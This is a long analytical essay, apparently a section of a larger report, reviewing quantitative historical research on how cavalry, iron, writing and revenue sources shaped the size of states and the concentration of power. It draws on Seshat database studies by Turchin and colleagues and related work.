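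This is evidence against a lasting monopoly on any kind of weapon, but it does not rule out other kinds of lead. MilTech records whether a polity used cavalry, not how much, so a state with 200 riders and one with 100,000 get the same code. A 50-year lead could also fall between two century marks and go unrecorded. And some areas may have acquired new weapons because a conqueror brought them, in which case domination would partly explain the convergence. Turchin and colleagues leave separating conquest from adoption to future work.

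### Seventeen explanations for larger societies

In the 2022 study, Turchin and colleagues reversed the question and asked what makes societies larger and more complex. Using the same number of societies and areas, they tried to predict the three measures of social complexity: scale, hierarchy and specialization of government. Their 17 predictors represented most of the explanations scholars have proposed.

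- Agriculture: tonnes of the main crop per hectare, and the number of years since farming became common.
- Functionalist theories, which hold that states grow because they solve shared problems: infrastructure, irrigation, the size of the largest city, markets, money and information systems.
- Size itself: population and territory, on the idea that large groups need new institutions to hold together.
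- Internal conflict: class divisions, the length of the chain of command, and reliance on grain, which rulers can seize more easily than root crops.
- Religion: belief in supernatural punishment for wrongdoing, and human sacrifice.
- External conflict: MilTech and IronCav.

This study uses MilTech as a proxy for the intensity of war, on the reasoning that people pay for expensive armour and walls when their neighbours threaten them. The team had tried to code the severity of war directly, with 17 indicators, but the evidence was too often missing. For the polities with good records, the correlation between severity and MilTech was above 0.9. A high MilTech score may therefore reflect threatening neighbours as much as a powerful army. IronCav is closer to a measure of a capability jump, since it records the arrival of two particular technologies.

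The team fitted a model for every possible combination of the 17 predictors, 2¹⁷ or 131,072 in all, and ranked them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances fit to the data against complexity. The formula is AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of coefficients the model has to estimate and L is the probability it gives to the data when those coefficients take their best-fitting values. A lower score is better. Without the 2k penalty for complexity, the model with all 17 predictors would always rank first, because adding a predictor can never worsen the fit to the data used to estimate the model. With the penalty, adding a predictor improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

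Four predictors stood out. The table gives the P value for each, which is the probability of seeing an association at least that strong if the predictor had no effect. "Weak" means the best model included the predictor but its P value was above 0.05.

| Predictor | Scale | Hierarchy | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop yield | below 0.05 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Years since farming became common | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | weak |
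| MilTech | weak | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| IronCav | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

Eight of the other 13 predictors, including irrigation, markets, money and infrastructure, appeared in none of the best models. The remaining five had weak effects, two of them negative. Information systems, one of the five, had a weak positive effect on two outcomes. Turchin and colleagues suggest that features such as roads and markets may help to maintain a large state once it exists, which would explain why earlier scholars found them alongside large states.

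The paper reports that MilTech has an additional effect on all three outcomes, but its effect on scale, meaning the size of polities, is not statistically significant, and the published equation for scale does not include it. Scale is the outcome that matters most for dominance, and the military evidence for it comes almost entirely from iron and cavalry. Romain Wacziarg, an economist on the team, said in UCLA Anderson Review's *Testing 17 Theories on the Development of Complex Civilizations* that the importance of agriculture was already well understood, but the strength of the military variables was not.

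The team then compared the best models with models that combined agriculture and functionalist predictors but left out war. The functionalist models scored 23.19 to 62.65 AIC units worse, depending on the outcome. By the usual rule, a model more than 10 units behind has essentially no support. Raising e to the power of half the gap gives a ratio that measures how much better supported the leading model is. This ratio is about 150 to 1 for a gap of 10, about 110,000 to 1 for a gap of 23.19, and about 40 trillion to 1 for a gap of 62.65.

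Odds of 40 trillion to 1 are not credible for a historical claim, and the ratios depend on assumptions that the data violate. The model's errors were not normally distributed, and successive centuries in one place are not independent observations. To allow for this, the team also estimated P values by bootstrap, drawing 10,000 random samples from the data by whole areas rather than single centuries. A bootstrap of that size can't measure a probability below 1 in 10,000, so the tiny P values for IronCav presumably come from the calculation that assumes normal errors, which the team describes as more lenient. AIC also compares only the models tested, so it can show that war is a better explanation than markets, but not that either is correct.

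The team also tested the model by leaving out Africa, fitting the model to the other nine world regions and predicting the African societies, then doing the same for each region in turn. The predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in each outcome, in large part because most societies change little from one century to the next. When the team removed past values from the best models, the remaining predictors still accounted for 58 to 71 per cent of the variation in the data used to fit the models.

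Turchin and his coauthors think cavalry drove the growth of states, rather than the reverse, because stateless people invented mounted warfare, only once, and large empires such as China had to go to great lengths to get horses. Turchin adds that riding became practical only after two mutations spread among horses in the third millennium BCE, one that made them tamer and one that made them better able to carry weight. He calls the mutations a historical accident with huge consequences. The 2022 paper still calls its causal interpretation provisional, since an unmeasured factor could have driven both the weapons and the growth of states.

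### How large an effect the equation implies

Turchin and colleagues published the best model for scale as an equation, which makes it possible to work out what the arrival of cavalry and iron would do to a typical polity:

Scale in the next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × Scale − 0.04 × Scale² + 0.10 × Agri + 0.00002 × AgriLag + 0.16 × IronCav + a random error

Agri is the crop yield in tonnes per hectare, and AgriLag is the number of years since farming became common. Scale is logarithmic, with 3 corresponding to about 1,000 people and 6 to about a million. The squared term is negative, so a polity's growth slows as it gets larger, and its size eventually settles at a level that depends on the other variables.

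Suppose a region has a yield of 1.5 tonnes per hectare and has farmed for 4,000 years. These add 0.15 and 0.08, which together with the −0.24 come to −0.01. At equilibrium, Scale is the same in one century as in the next. Calling that value S and ignoring the random error gives

0.04S² − 0.2S + 0.01 − 0.16 × IronCav = 0.

With neither iron nor cavalry, the stable solution is S = 4.95, a polity of about 89,000 people. With one of the two it is 5.66, or about 460,000 people, and with both it is 6.24, or about 1.7 million. Going from neither to both raises S by 1.29, roughly a twentyfold increase in population.

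The growth takes centuries. The next table shows the result of applying the equation once per century to a polity that starts at its old equilibrium when IronCav switches from 0 to 2.

| Centuries after the switch | Scale | Approximate population | Share of the shift in Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.95 | 89,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 5.27 | 190,000 | 25% |
| 2 | 5.52 | 330,000 | 44% |
| 3 | 5.72 | 520,000 | 59% |
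| 4 | 5.86 | 730,000 | 71% |
| 10 | 6.19 | 1.6 million | 96% |

The population doubles in the first century. After four centuries the polity has completed about 70 per cent of the shift in Scale but has only about 40 per cent of its final population, because each equal step on a logarithmic scale adds more people than the last.

Farming has a much smaller effect in this equation. To match the effect of iron and cavalry, crop yields would have to rise by 3.2 tonnes per hectare, more than the whole range of yields in the study's data, or a region would need an extra 16,000 years of farming. Agriculture still matters, since a polity needs people to recruit and food for them, but it improved too gradually to produce a sudden change.

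These results are only illustrative, because the published coefficients are rounded to one or two significant figures. A coefficient printed as 1.2 could be anything from 1.15 to 1.25, and one printed as 0.04 anything from 0.035 to 0.045. Across those ranges, the starting polity could have fewer than 2,000 people or more than 12 million, so the population figures in the table are not estimates for any real society. The size of the jump varies less, from about twelvefold to thirty-nine-fold, so rounding does not change the direction of the effect or its rough size.

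### Three or four centuries, then a plateau

The historical sequence looks much like the one the equation produces. Bronze weapons spread in Afro-Eurasia from about 3000 BCE, and Akkad in Mesopotamia and the Old Kingdom in Egypt then became the first states larger than 100,000 square kilometres. Chariots came next, along with powerful composite bows that archers could shoot from them. The largest states of the late Bronze Age were about ten times the size of their predecessors, and New Kingdom Egypt passed a million square kilometres. After a general collapse, the maximum size fell again.

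Cavalry and iron brought megaempires, which are empires of more than 3 million square kilometres. Turchin and colleagues found that megaempires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry in each major region of Eurasia. The delay after iron varied much more, which suggests that horses mattered more. The European colonial empires similarly appeared 300 to 400 years after effective guns. By comparison, the most common delay between the adoption of farming and the first state above 100,000 square kilometres was two thousand years, and 23 per cent of early farming regions had produced no such state by 1500 CE.

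The equation also implies a delay of several centuries, but this is weak confirmation because the equation was fitted to the same history. The delay is evidence against the simplest version of the dominance claim. Three or four centuries was long enough for cavalry to reach many of the polities in a region, so a brief monopoly on cavalry probably did not build the megaempires.

Turchin and colleagues say that after the first cavalry empires, maximum territory fluctuated around 3 million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder. This figure can only be a typical level, because some empires were far larger. Common estimates put the Umayyad Caliphate at about 11 million square kilometres in the eighth century and the Mongol Empire at about 24 million around 1300. Both soon lost their unity, so they are consistent with a limit on the size that states could maintain for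 more than a few generations.

A simulation by James Bennett, a member of the Seshat team, offers one explanation for such a limit. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* divides Afro-Eurasia into regions of about 25,000 square kilometres and models its states from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Each state in the model has many farmers and a small class of warriors, and it can annex a region on its border if it can send 20 per cent more warriors there than the occupier can. Distant armies need supply officers, who themselves need supplies, so the number of warriors available to fight drops steeply with distance. Every state therefore has a maximum reach, which depends on how efficiently it can move supplies.

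When a state in the simulation reaches its limit, it runs out of new land but its warrior class keeps growing. Once that class is too large for the land to support, the state splits in a civil war. Each half then governs from its own centre and can reach places that the old capital could not, so new states spread across the map. Military pressure from the steppe raises the limit, and the simulated states grow rapidly after 600 BCE, as the real ones did. Two earlier models accounted for 60 to 65 per cent of the variation in where large states were located over the period, but neither reproduced this rapid growth.

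Bennett had to supply the model with the places and dates of the first states, the invention of cavalry, the improvements in farming and the long-distance transport routes. The simulation therefore shows that steppe pressure and supply limits would be enough to produce the pattern, given the right starting conditions. It also shows that the size of the largest states could stay high for two thousand years while the states themselves kept breaking up, which a graph of maximum size does not show.

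### Cases in the Americas

Horses brought to the Americas by the Spanish spread north from Mexico, and by the eighteenth century the Comanches dominated the southern Great Plains and raided deep into Mexico and Texas. Turchin compares their rise to that of the steppe empires. The Comanches got metal goods and French guns through trade in the mid-eighteenth century, so he overstates the case when he writes that they had neither steel nor guns, but the horses came first. The Comanches became powerful even as European diseases kept reducing their numbers.

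Before 1500 the Americas had few very large states, as the theory predicts. Turchin and colleagues note that Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, had about as many people as Naples, the largest city in the Habsburg Empire that conquered it. But the Aztecs moved troops and supplies on foot and, by Turchin and colleagues' estimate, controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. Other estimates, which include the provinces that paid tribute, run to more than 200,000, still far less than the Roman Empire controlled.

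The Inca Empire is the exception, a megaempire without horses. Turchin and colleagues point to the llama, which could carry loads. Walter Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world who is sympathetic to the project, writes in *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026) that llamas do little to explain such an extensive and diverse empire, and that the 2022 paper "papered over" the problem. The Inca case shows that cavalry was not necessary for a very large state, though one exception does not refute a statistical tendency. Llamas cannot carry armed riders into battle, so if they were the cause, they mattered for transport rather than as a new way to fight.

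In Hawaii, one chief used Western weapons to unite the islands within 32 years, which fits the dominance claim better than anything in the Eurasian record. The case is unusual, though, because the weapons came from outside and the islands were small and isolated.

### What Turchin's book changes

*The Great Holocene Transformation* (Turchin 2025) places these results in a general account of the past 10,000 years, in which competition between societies forced people to cooperate in ever larger groups. The project behind the book has data on more than 800 societies, according to a Eurasia Review piece of the same title. Scheidel reports that in one of the book's analyses, covering 536 polities, a single score can capture 79 per cent of the variation in their complexity. Societies with large populations, for example, also tended to have more levels of command and more specialized officials.

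The clearest change from the 2022 study is that Turchin now ranks cavalry ahead of iron. The study combined the two in one score because they had spread so closely together that it could not separate their effects. The book's evidence includes a table of four Eurasian regions where empires of unprecedented size appeared 300 to 400 years after cavalry. Turchin also connects cavalry to the spread of new religions and philosophies in the first millennium BCE, including Buddhism and Confucianism, arguing that very large empires needed something to hold them together.

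The book is only partly a second test, despite its larger sample. Turchin (2025), in *Peter Turchin's new book*, calls the 2022 article the project's crowning achievement and says it gave him the last pieces he needed to start writing in earnest. Largely the same group of people produced the theory, the database and the main tests of the theory against the data. Few historians have examined the result. When Scheidel looked up the 20 most recent works to cite each of several books by Turchin, he found almost no conventional history among them. He also notes that the book leaves out causes that operate over shorter periods, such as the decisions of particular rulers. Those causes matter most in scenarios where a small group seizes an opportunity.

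### Larger states or fewer rulers

These studies measure the size and organization of individual polities, so they are evidence about how power is concentrated between polities. That evidence is indirect, because the largest states' share of the world cannot be calculated from Seshat's 35 areas. Still, when polities in a region grow twentyfold and the region's population grows by much less, the region must have fewer independent polities than before.

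The studies do not measure how concentrated power is within a polity. Rome ruled more than a million square kilometres by the first century BCE, while its citizens still elected their magistrates every year. Under Augustus it became a monarchy of similar size. The Achaemenid Empire had also passed a million square kilometres, under a king. The scale variable classes all three as very large polities. The Comanches are an even clearer case, since they dominated a large region with no single ruler, and many separate bands made their own decisions.

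Iron and cavalry predicted more levels of hierarchy, but a count of levels doesn't show whether the people at the top gained power. The study includes the "iron law of oligarchy", the idea that a longer chain of command gives more power to the people at the top. But it tests only whether long chains of command led to later growth in scale or specialized government, and they did not.

Turchin's theory does not predict narrower rule. It holds that war eliminates polities whose members fail to cooperate, which seems to put a ruler with discontented subjects at a disadvantage. Turchin writes that the process produced oppression and inequality, but also institutions that improve people's welfare. Conquest does reduce the number of people who hold supreme power in a region, as when one Hawaiian king replaced several chiefs. But neither MilTech nor IronCav records what determined whether that king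 then had to share his decisions with more people or fewer.

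## The view that writing and records make large-scale rule possible

A ruler who conquers land still has to find out what it produces, collect a share of it and make distant officials obey. On this view, writing made that possible. In *Against the Grain*, the political scientist James Scott quotes the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who thought that writing "appears to be necessary for the centralized, stratified state to reproduce itself". If that is right, the capability jumps that matter most for concentrated power may be improvements in handling information.

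### What rulers gain from records

The most direct use of records is taxation. A written survey of fields and yields helps a ruler estimate the harvest more accurately. Overestimating it may provoke a revolt or drive people away, and underestimating it loses revenue. Writing also lets a ruler send orders over distances where a messenger's memory would be unreliable, and records let the central government check its officials. For example, if 500 sacks are recorded on a tablet as received by a granary, the man in charge has to account for all of them.

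Controlling officials becomes harder as a state grows. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (Currie, Campenni and colleagues, 2021) summarizes an argument from the archaeologist Charles Spencer. The leader of a large territory can't perform every task in person, but a deputy with full authority over a province may become a rival. The solution is to give each subordinate control of only one activity, such as land, taxes or the army, but this creates many more officials to keep track of.

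Writing and records could make states larger without changing how many people govern them. But Stasavage (2020), in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, links better information to rule by fewer people. In what he calls early democracy, a ruler governed with a council or assembly whose members did not owe their positions to him. Rulers put up with councils partly because the members knew what their districts produced and the rulers did not. Bureaucrats who could measure production and send written reports gave rulers this information, so a ruler could tax and conscript people without asking a council. Stasavage concludes that technical progress often, but not always, weakened early democracy.

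### One dimension of complexity

In 2018 Turchin and his coauthors combined 51 Seshat variables into nine measures for 285 polities. Four of the measures describe size and hierarchy, and the others cover government, infrastructure, writing, the kinds of text in use, and money. The team then examined how well a single number could summarize all nine.

A simpler example shows how this method, principal component analysis, works. Suppose a tailor measures the height, arm length and leg length of 1,000 people. Tall people usually have long arms and legs, so one number for overall size predicts each measurement fairly well. That number is the first principal component, the weighted combination of the measurements that captures the most variation between people. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. It might separate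 long-legged from short-legged people of the same overall size.

In Seshat's data, the first principal component captured about 77 per cent of the variation. Polities with more people also tended to have more levels of command, more specialized officials and more kinds of text. Currie and colleagues think the measures rise together because large societies need such institutions to coordinate their members. The result does not show whether size or the institutions came first. It also cannot show that writing caused complexity, because writing and texts are two of the nine measures used to define complexity.

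### Growth in size, then information, then size

In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the same data and also examined the second component. It captures only 6 per cent of the variation, but a small component can still follow a regular pattern. They demonstrate this with points along a wavy line, where the first component captures 98 per cent of the variation but each point's height still depends exactly on its position along the wave.

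The table gives the loading of each measure, which is its correlation with the component.

| Measure | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Territory | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| Population of the capital | 0.89 | −0.27 |
| Levels of hierarchy | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| Government | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Infrastructure | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Writing | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Texts | 0.92 | 0.24 |
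| Money | 0.80 | 0.28 |

All nine measures rise with the first component. A polity scores high on the second component if it has more writing, money and texts than is usual at its level of complexity, and low if it is unusually large for that level.

Shin and colleagues ordered 414 data points by their score on the first component. They averaged the second-component scores inside a one-unit window, then moved the window half a unit at a time. The average fell, rose and fell again.

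- Up to a first-component score of about −2.5, size grew faster than information processing. Upper Egypt around 3600 BCE and Iceland around 1000 CE were both near this turning point, which Shin and colleagues call the scale threshold.
- From −2.5 to −0.5, writing, texts and money grew faster than size. Susiana around 3000 BCE was near the upper turning point, the information threshold.
- Above −0.5, size grew faster again.

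They infer that poor records and means of exchange limit how large a polity can grow, and that better ones let it grow further. They also suggest that some states may have collapsed because their information processing never caught up with their size, but they consider Seshat too small to test this.

A few unusual cases could have produced such an average, so the team also traced each area through time. Nearly every Old World area showed the rise between the two thresholds. Most of the six areas in the Americas did not get that far. Cahokia, a large settlement near modern St Louis, peaked at −2.57 around 1200 CE, just short of the scale threshold. Of the six, only Cuzco, under the Incas, crossed the information threshold. Shin and colleagues suspect that a lack of animals able to carry people or heavy loads kept most American societies too small to need writing. If so, transport limited how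 large societies grew, and writing followed once a society had outgrown simpler methods.

### How much of the pattern comes from the scoring

The way Seshat scores information could produce the same three phases even if information had no effect on size. Population and territory can keep rising, but a score built from yes-or-no variables starts at zero and can't rise further once every answer is yes. Suppose a society's size rises by one point at every step, while its information score stays at 0 until step 4, climbs to its maximum of 12 by step 8, and stays there.

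| Step | Size | Information | Information minus size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The last column, which works roughly like the second component, falls, rises and falls. Yet size grew at the same rate throughout.

The lower limit is partly real, since villages did grow into larger societies before anyone there kept written records. The upper limit is more of a problem because information processing kept improving in old literate states, through cheaper paper, printing and better accounting, after most of Seshat's variables had reached "present". Shin and colleagues acknowledge that this saturation might explain why the most complex societies look so alike in the data. They used simulations to argue that saturation did not create the cluster of polities with high first-component scores, but that argument does not cover the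 final fall in the second component.

The graph also has complexity, not time, on its horizontal axis. It shows that size accounts for more of the change after the information threshold, but not that states grew faster after crossing it. To test that, one would compare growth per century just before and just after the crossing. Shin and colleagues drew their main conclusions by inspecting the graphs.

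The effect is also modest. The second component accounts for 12 per cent of the variation in territory and 10 per cent of the variation in writing, calculated by squaring each measure's loading on that component.

Some societies fit the pattern less well than others. The Incas, who kept their records on knotted cords called quipus, crossed the information threshold with a second-component score of −2.26, far below the usual level. Shin and colleagues say that small societies with sophisticated information processing do not appear in the data, but medieval Iceland came close to being one. With perhaps 50,000 people, it produced written laws, histories and sagas.

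Kansai, the region around Osaka and Kyoto, fits the sequence better. It scored −0.57 on the first component in 400 CE, 0.20 in 500 and 1.64 in 600, and its dominant clan expanded its territory during those two centuries. Seshat's *Social Complexity / Kinds of Written Documents* lists written histories as absent there until 399, and the coder's sources date the arrival of Chinese writing, via Korea, to the early fifth century. But mounted warfare reached Japan from Korea at about the same time. With one observation per century, nobody can tell from the codes whether the clan adopted writing or mounted warfare first, or which mattered more.

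Thresholds in this dataset also call for caution because studies disagree about whether they are real. *The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman 2020) found that 271 societies in a version of Seshat fell into two clearly separate types, which suggests a real boundary between simple and complex societies. Shin and colleagues also found two clusters but concluded that they were probably a statistical artifact. Seshat's records begin at different dates and levels of complexity in different places, and that alone can make scores bunch together.

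### Why the 2022 study found no clear effect

In a 2022 study, Turchin and colleagues asked more directly whether a polity with better information systems grows more over the next century than one of the same initial size with similar farming and weapons.

The study's information score adds up 13 yes-or-no variables. Four concern the means of recording: memory aids, non-written records, a script and written records. The other nine are kinds of text: lists, calendars, sacred texts, religious literature, practical manuals, history, philosophy, science and fiction. The score had a positive coefficient in the best models for two of the three outcomes, but it was not statistically significant for any of them.

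This is consistent with the pattern that Shin and colleagues found. They described the order in which size and information usually rise, and that order would be the same if war made states grow and the larger states then hired scribes. In that case, the regression would show no additional effect of information after accounting for everything else in the model.

Information may also have helped without the regression detecting it. The models add up the separate effects of each predictor, so a benefit that existed only for polities of a certain size, as the threshold theory proposes, would be diluted across all the others. The sample also has few large states without writing to compare with the literate ones. And writing often spread together with weapons, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. Seshat quotes a historian's account of Chinese refugees who joined the Xianbei,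 a nomadic people of the steppe, in the third century CE, taught them to make Chinese-style arms and armour, and introduced some literacy.

But IronCav, the score for iron and cavalry, is at least as crude as the information measure, and it strongly predicted all three outcomes. A large, general effect of writing on the growth of states should have shown up at least weakly in the same data. A smaller effect, or one confined to a particular stage, remains possible.

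### Whether writing came before states

Some large states never had writing. Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan (2024) give the Incas and the Asante of West Africa as examples in *Writing and the State*, and note that the earliest states emerged before writing did. So writing is not necessary for a state, though writing might still make states more likely or more capable.

They report that Stasavage tested the first possibility in a 2021 handbook chapter. He found that writing had about as large an effect on the origin of states as land suited to cereals did, and that it made bureaucrats and formal taxation more likely. But most of his observations come from the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample and date from between 1800 and 1950 CE, about five thousand years after the first writing. They are therefore poor evidence about what happened when writing was new.

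Benati and colleagues collected data on 32 polities in Mesopotamia and western Iran at 50-year intervals from 3450 to 2900 BCE, the period when writing emerged. Administrators there had long used clay tokens to represent goods. They later sealed the tokens inside clay balls, and then pressed tokens into flat tablets to leave numerical marks. Around 3300 BCE, officials at Uruk, the largest city of the time, developed true writing, which could list people and resources and combine many transactions in one document. Nearly all of the earliest texts are administrative.

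The study compared each polity with itself before and after it adopted writing. Adopters built more and larger government buildings, and more often left seals and images that suggest several levels of administration. Fortifications and metal weapons showed no such change, but were associated with the earlier numerical tablets. The results were similar when the team measured outcomes 50 years after adoption.

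However, once the team controlled for factors that might explain who adopted writing, only the link with administrative scenes on seals remained. Rule by religious elites predicted adoption well, while closeness to Uruk and size did not. Temple authorities may have adopted writing, which then strengthened their administration, and this is the explanation Benati and colleagues favour. It is also possible that temple authorities built large offices and hired scribes for the same reasons, and that writing added little.

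Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation and writing*, inferred the order of events in 868 cultures worldwide from a family tree of languages, the same method used in the study of Austronesian cultures. They tested Scott's theory that early states were protection rackets that taxed grain, and that writing began as a record of the taxes. In their summary for general readers, *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, they say that intensive farming, with irrigation and fertilizer, was as likely to be a result of states as a cause. Grain growing tended to come before states, and writing was more likely to appear in societies that already raised taxes. This order agrees with the evidence from Uruk that administrators came before scribes.

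Grain could explain both states and writing. Mayshar (2019) and his coauthors argue that grain led to hierarchy because an elite could easily tax it. If they are right, some of the association between writing and states comes from what people grew. The 2022 Seshat study included a grain variable based on this idea but found no support for it, since reliance on grain had a weak negative coefficient in one of its models. But the study measured the growth of polities of every size, and grain may have mattered mainly when a polity first became a state.

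Uruk is also a test of the dominance claim, since it had writing before anyone else. Its trade and culture spread widely in the fourth millennium BCE, and some historians think it took tribute from its neighbours. But the expansion had begun before writing appeared, and Uruk's northern outposts collapsed after about 3200 BCE as the climate became drier. The literate communities that followed in southern Mesopotamia were separate city-states, which Akkad united almost a thousand years after writing was invented. The interval was much shorter in Egypt, where the earliest known writing is only a century or two older than the country's unification around 3100 BCE.

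### What a code for writing leaves out

Seshat's information score is a poor measure of jumps in surveillance because it doesn't record how much a ruler could find out about his subjects, or how quickly. Fiction or philosophy raises a polity's score as much as written records do. Couriers and postal stations, which determine how fast a ruler hears of trouble, count towards the infrastructure score instead. Full-time bureaucrats count towards specialization of government, which the 2022 study treats as an outcome. The information score also leaves out the literacy rate, the number of officials and the share of the population that the records covered.

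This can hide large differences between states, such as Rome and Han China. Both were enormous, and both had writing, histories and philosophy. Yet according to Stasavage, the late Roman bureaucracy had about 30,000 officials, only a quarter as many as Han China's. Charlemagne's empire, which covered much of western Europe around 800 CE, also had writing but could not use it to control its agents. Its government divided the land north of the Alps into about 600 counties and tried to appoint an outsider as count of each. By 802 it was already letting some local magnates run their own counties, and over time this became normal.

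A yes-or-no code therefore marks the start of a process that took thousands of years. A state that already had every kind of text would score no higher if its ruler gained a technology for reading everyone's letters, although that is closer to what forecasts of AI surveillance describe. The null result of 2022 is evidence about the spread of literate culture, but it provides little evidence about a sudden gain in the power to watch people.

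The codes also omit who could read. In early Mesopotamia, only a small group attached to palaces and temples could, and Benati and colleagues suggest that central control of writing left other people little chance to use it against the state. After about 2000 BCE, merchants and others began to keep private archives. A code of "present" covers both situations, although access to writing was close to exclusive only in the first.

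In the only direct comparison between writing and shared rule, Stasavage (2021) found that societies with writing in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample were just as likely to have councils as those without it. This does not support the claim that writing favors narrower rule. The comparison does not track individual councils before and after writing was adopted, but it suggests that writing can serve both shared and narrower rule. Athens carved its assembly's decrees in stone for citizens to read, and Iceland had no king when its assembly ordered the laws written down in 1117.

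## The view that revenue and institutions decide who rules within a state

If writing can serve an assembly as well as a king, something else must explain which of them governs. The archaeologists Richard Blanton, Lane Fargher and Gary Feinman and the political scientist David Stasavage propose that it depends on how rulers pay for government. Rulers who live on their people's taxes and labour need those people to cooperate and usually have to share some power in return, while rulers who have a source of income they alone control, such as a silver mine, can govern without anyone's consent.

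This view concerns rule by fewer people within a state, not dominance. It is the closest historical parallel to the forecast that governments will neglect their citizens once AI produces most of the wealth.

### A bargain over taxes

Blanton and Fargher (2009), in *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, distinguish two kinds of revenue. Internal revenue comes from most of the population, through taxes on harvests, crafts and markets or through labour that people owe the state. External revenue comes from sources that the ruler controls directly, such as royal estates, plunder, trade monopolies and slaves. "External" here means outside the taxpaying population, so a royal estate next to the capital counts as external.

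Taxpayers can bargain because collecting taxes from unwilling people is expensive. In Scientific American's *What archaeology reveals about the rise of all-powerful rulers*, Feinman adds that people in the premodern world could often move away, so a ruler who needed taxpayers had to attract them. A ruler with a mine or a trade route only has to pay a few people to guard it. Feinman thinks such rulers more often ignored their citizens than terrorized them.

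In the theory, which Blanton and Fargher take largely from the political scientist Margaret Levi, each taxpayer would prefer that others paid, even though all would benefit from cooperating, and none can be sure that the ruler will keep his promises. A state that depends on taxes therefore needs ways to catch evaders, hear complaints, punish corrupt officials and hold the ruler to his promises. If the theory is right, states with more internal revenue should have more public goods (such as roads and water supplies), better-regulated officials and more control over their rulers.

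### Thirty states

Blanton and Fargher tested this on 30 premodern states, ten of them in sub-Saharan Africa. They classed each state's revenue as mainly external, mainly internal or mixed, then combined the last two classes because their results did not differ statistically. The table gives the average scores, with the possible range in brackets.

| Outcome | External revenue (14 states) | Internal or mixed revenue (16 states) | Correlation with revenue type |
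|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (10–30) | 13.2 | 20.1 | 0.79 |
| Regulation of officials (5–15) | 8.0 | 11.0 | 0.61 |
| Control over the ruler (6–18) | 8.7 | 11.4 | 0.44 |

The correlation between internal revenue and control over the ruler is the weakest of the three, but it matters most for narrower rule. A ruler who depends on farmers' taxes has a good reason to build them canals, but he can do so without letting anyone overrule him. Mughal India had internal revenue and the second-highest score for public goods, 23.5, but scored only 9.5 for control over the ruler. Tibet also had internal revenue and got the lowest possible score for control, 6. The Swahili town of Lamu, on the coast of what is now Kenya, had external revenue and scored 14.5 for control.

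The individual scores, unlike the averages, show that external revenue nearly always went with a weakly controlled ruler, but dependence on taxpayers did not reliably produce a strongly controlled one. Only two of the 14 states with external revenue, Lamu and the Oyo Empire of the Yoruba, scored 10 or more for control over the ruler, compared with eight of the other 16. If this pattern is general, a ruler's need for other people makes shared power possible but does not guarantee it.

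The coding was fairly careful. For about 80 per cent of the states, Blanton and Fargher coded separately, then compared their codes and settled disagreements by returning to the sources. But they scored each state for a single period, so they could not test whether its revenue changed before its government did.

### How palaces and plazas become a score

Many early societies have little or no written record of how they were governed. Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026), in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, therefore built an autocracy index that can also be scored from ruins. They applied it to 31 polities in Europe, Asia and the Americas, scoring Rome in seven periods and three other polities in two periods each, for a total of 40 observations.

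The index uses 27 proxies in six groups. The first four groups measure how concentrated power was, and the last two measure how far ordinary people were excluded.

- Where leaders made decisions: six proxies, including whether there was a palace and how much larger it was than an average house.
- Who made the decisions: five proxies, including monuments to individual rulers and whether office passed down a family line.
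- Checks on rulers: five proxies, including power-sharing institutions and public buildings that could hold large groups.
- How rulers presented themselves: three proxies, including whether public art glorified a dynasty or showed everyday life.
- Where people could meet: five proxies, including the size of the largest plaza and whether access to it was restricted.
- What people could find out: three proxies, including whether writing had a restricted audience.

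Each proxy gets a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is the more autocratic answer. The team averages the scores within each group and adds up the six averages, so the index runs from 0 to 6. The team leaves proxies with no evidence out of the average instead of counting them as 0. Concentration of power carries twice the weight of exclusion because it has four groups and exclusion has two. Each proxy also carries more weight in a smaller group. When the evidence is complete, changing one answer from 0 to 1 raises the index by a third of a point in a group of three and by a sixth in a group of six.

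The next table applies some of these rules to well-known features of democratic Athens and Tikal, a Maya city in present-day Guatemala. The team's scores for individual proxies may differ from those shown here.

| Proxy | Athens | Tikal |
|---|---|---|
| Place of decision | Council house: 0 | Palace with throne rooms: 1 |
| Monuments to rulers | No ruler to honour: 0 | Carved stones portraying kings: 1 |
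| Succession | Most magistrates chosen by lot: 0 | Hereditary kings: 1 |
| Power-sharing | Assembly, council and courts: 0 | No comparable institutions known: 1 |
| Shape of the decision-making room | Rectangular council house beside a round hall: disputable | Rectangular throne rooms: 1 |

The last row shows how weak a single proxy can be. A circular room counts as more democratic because people in it can all see one another, yet the famous Athenian council met in a rectangular building. Feinman argues that with so many proxies, a dispute over one hardly affects the result.

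The method is most useful where there are no readable texts. At Teotihuacan, near modern Mexico City, archaeologists in recent years tunneled under the three largest pyramids and found offerings and sacrificial victims, but no royal tomb. Archaeologists had once taken the site's enormous pyramids as proof of a powerful king. The murals usually show groups of unnamed people. The tops of the pyramids have room for ten or more people to meet, while the temples at Tikal have room for two or three at most. According to Arizona State University's *Deep history of democracy* (2026), Teotihuacan scored closer to the collective end of the scale and Tikal closer to the autocratic end.

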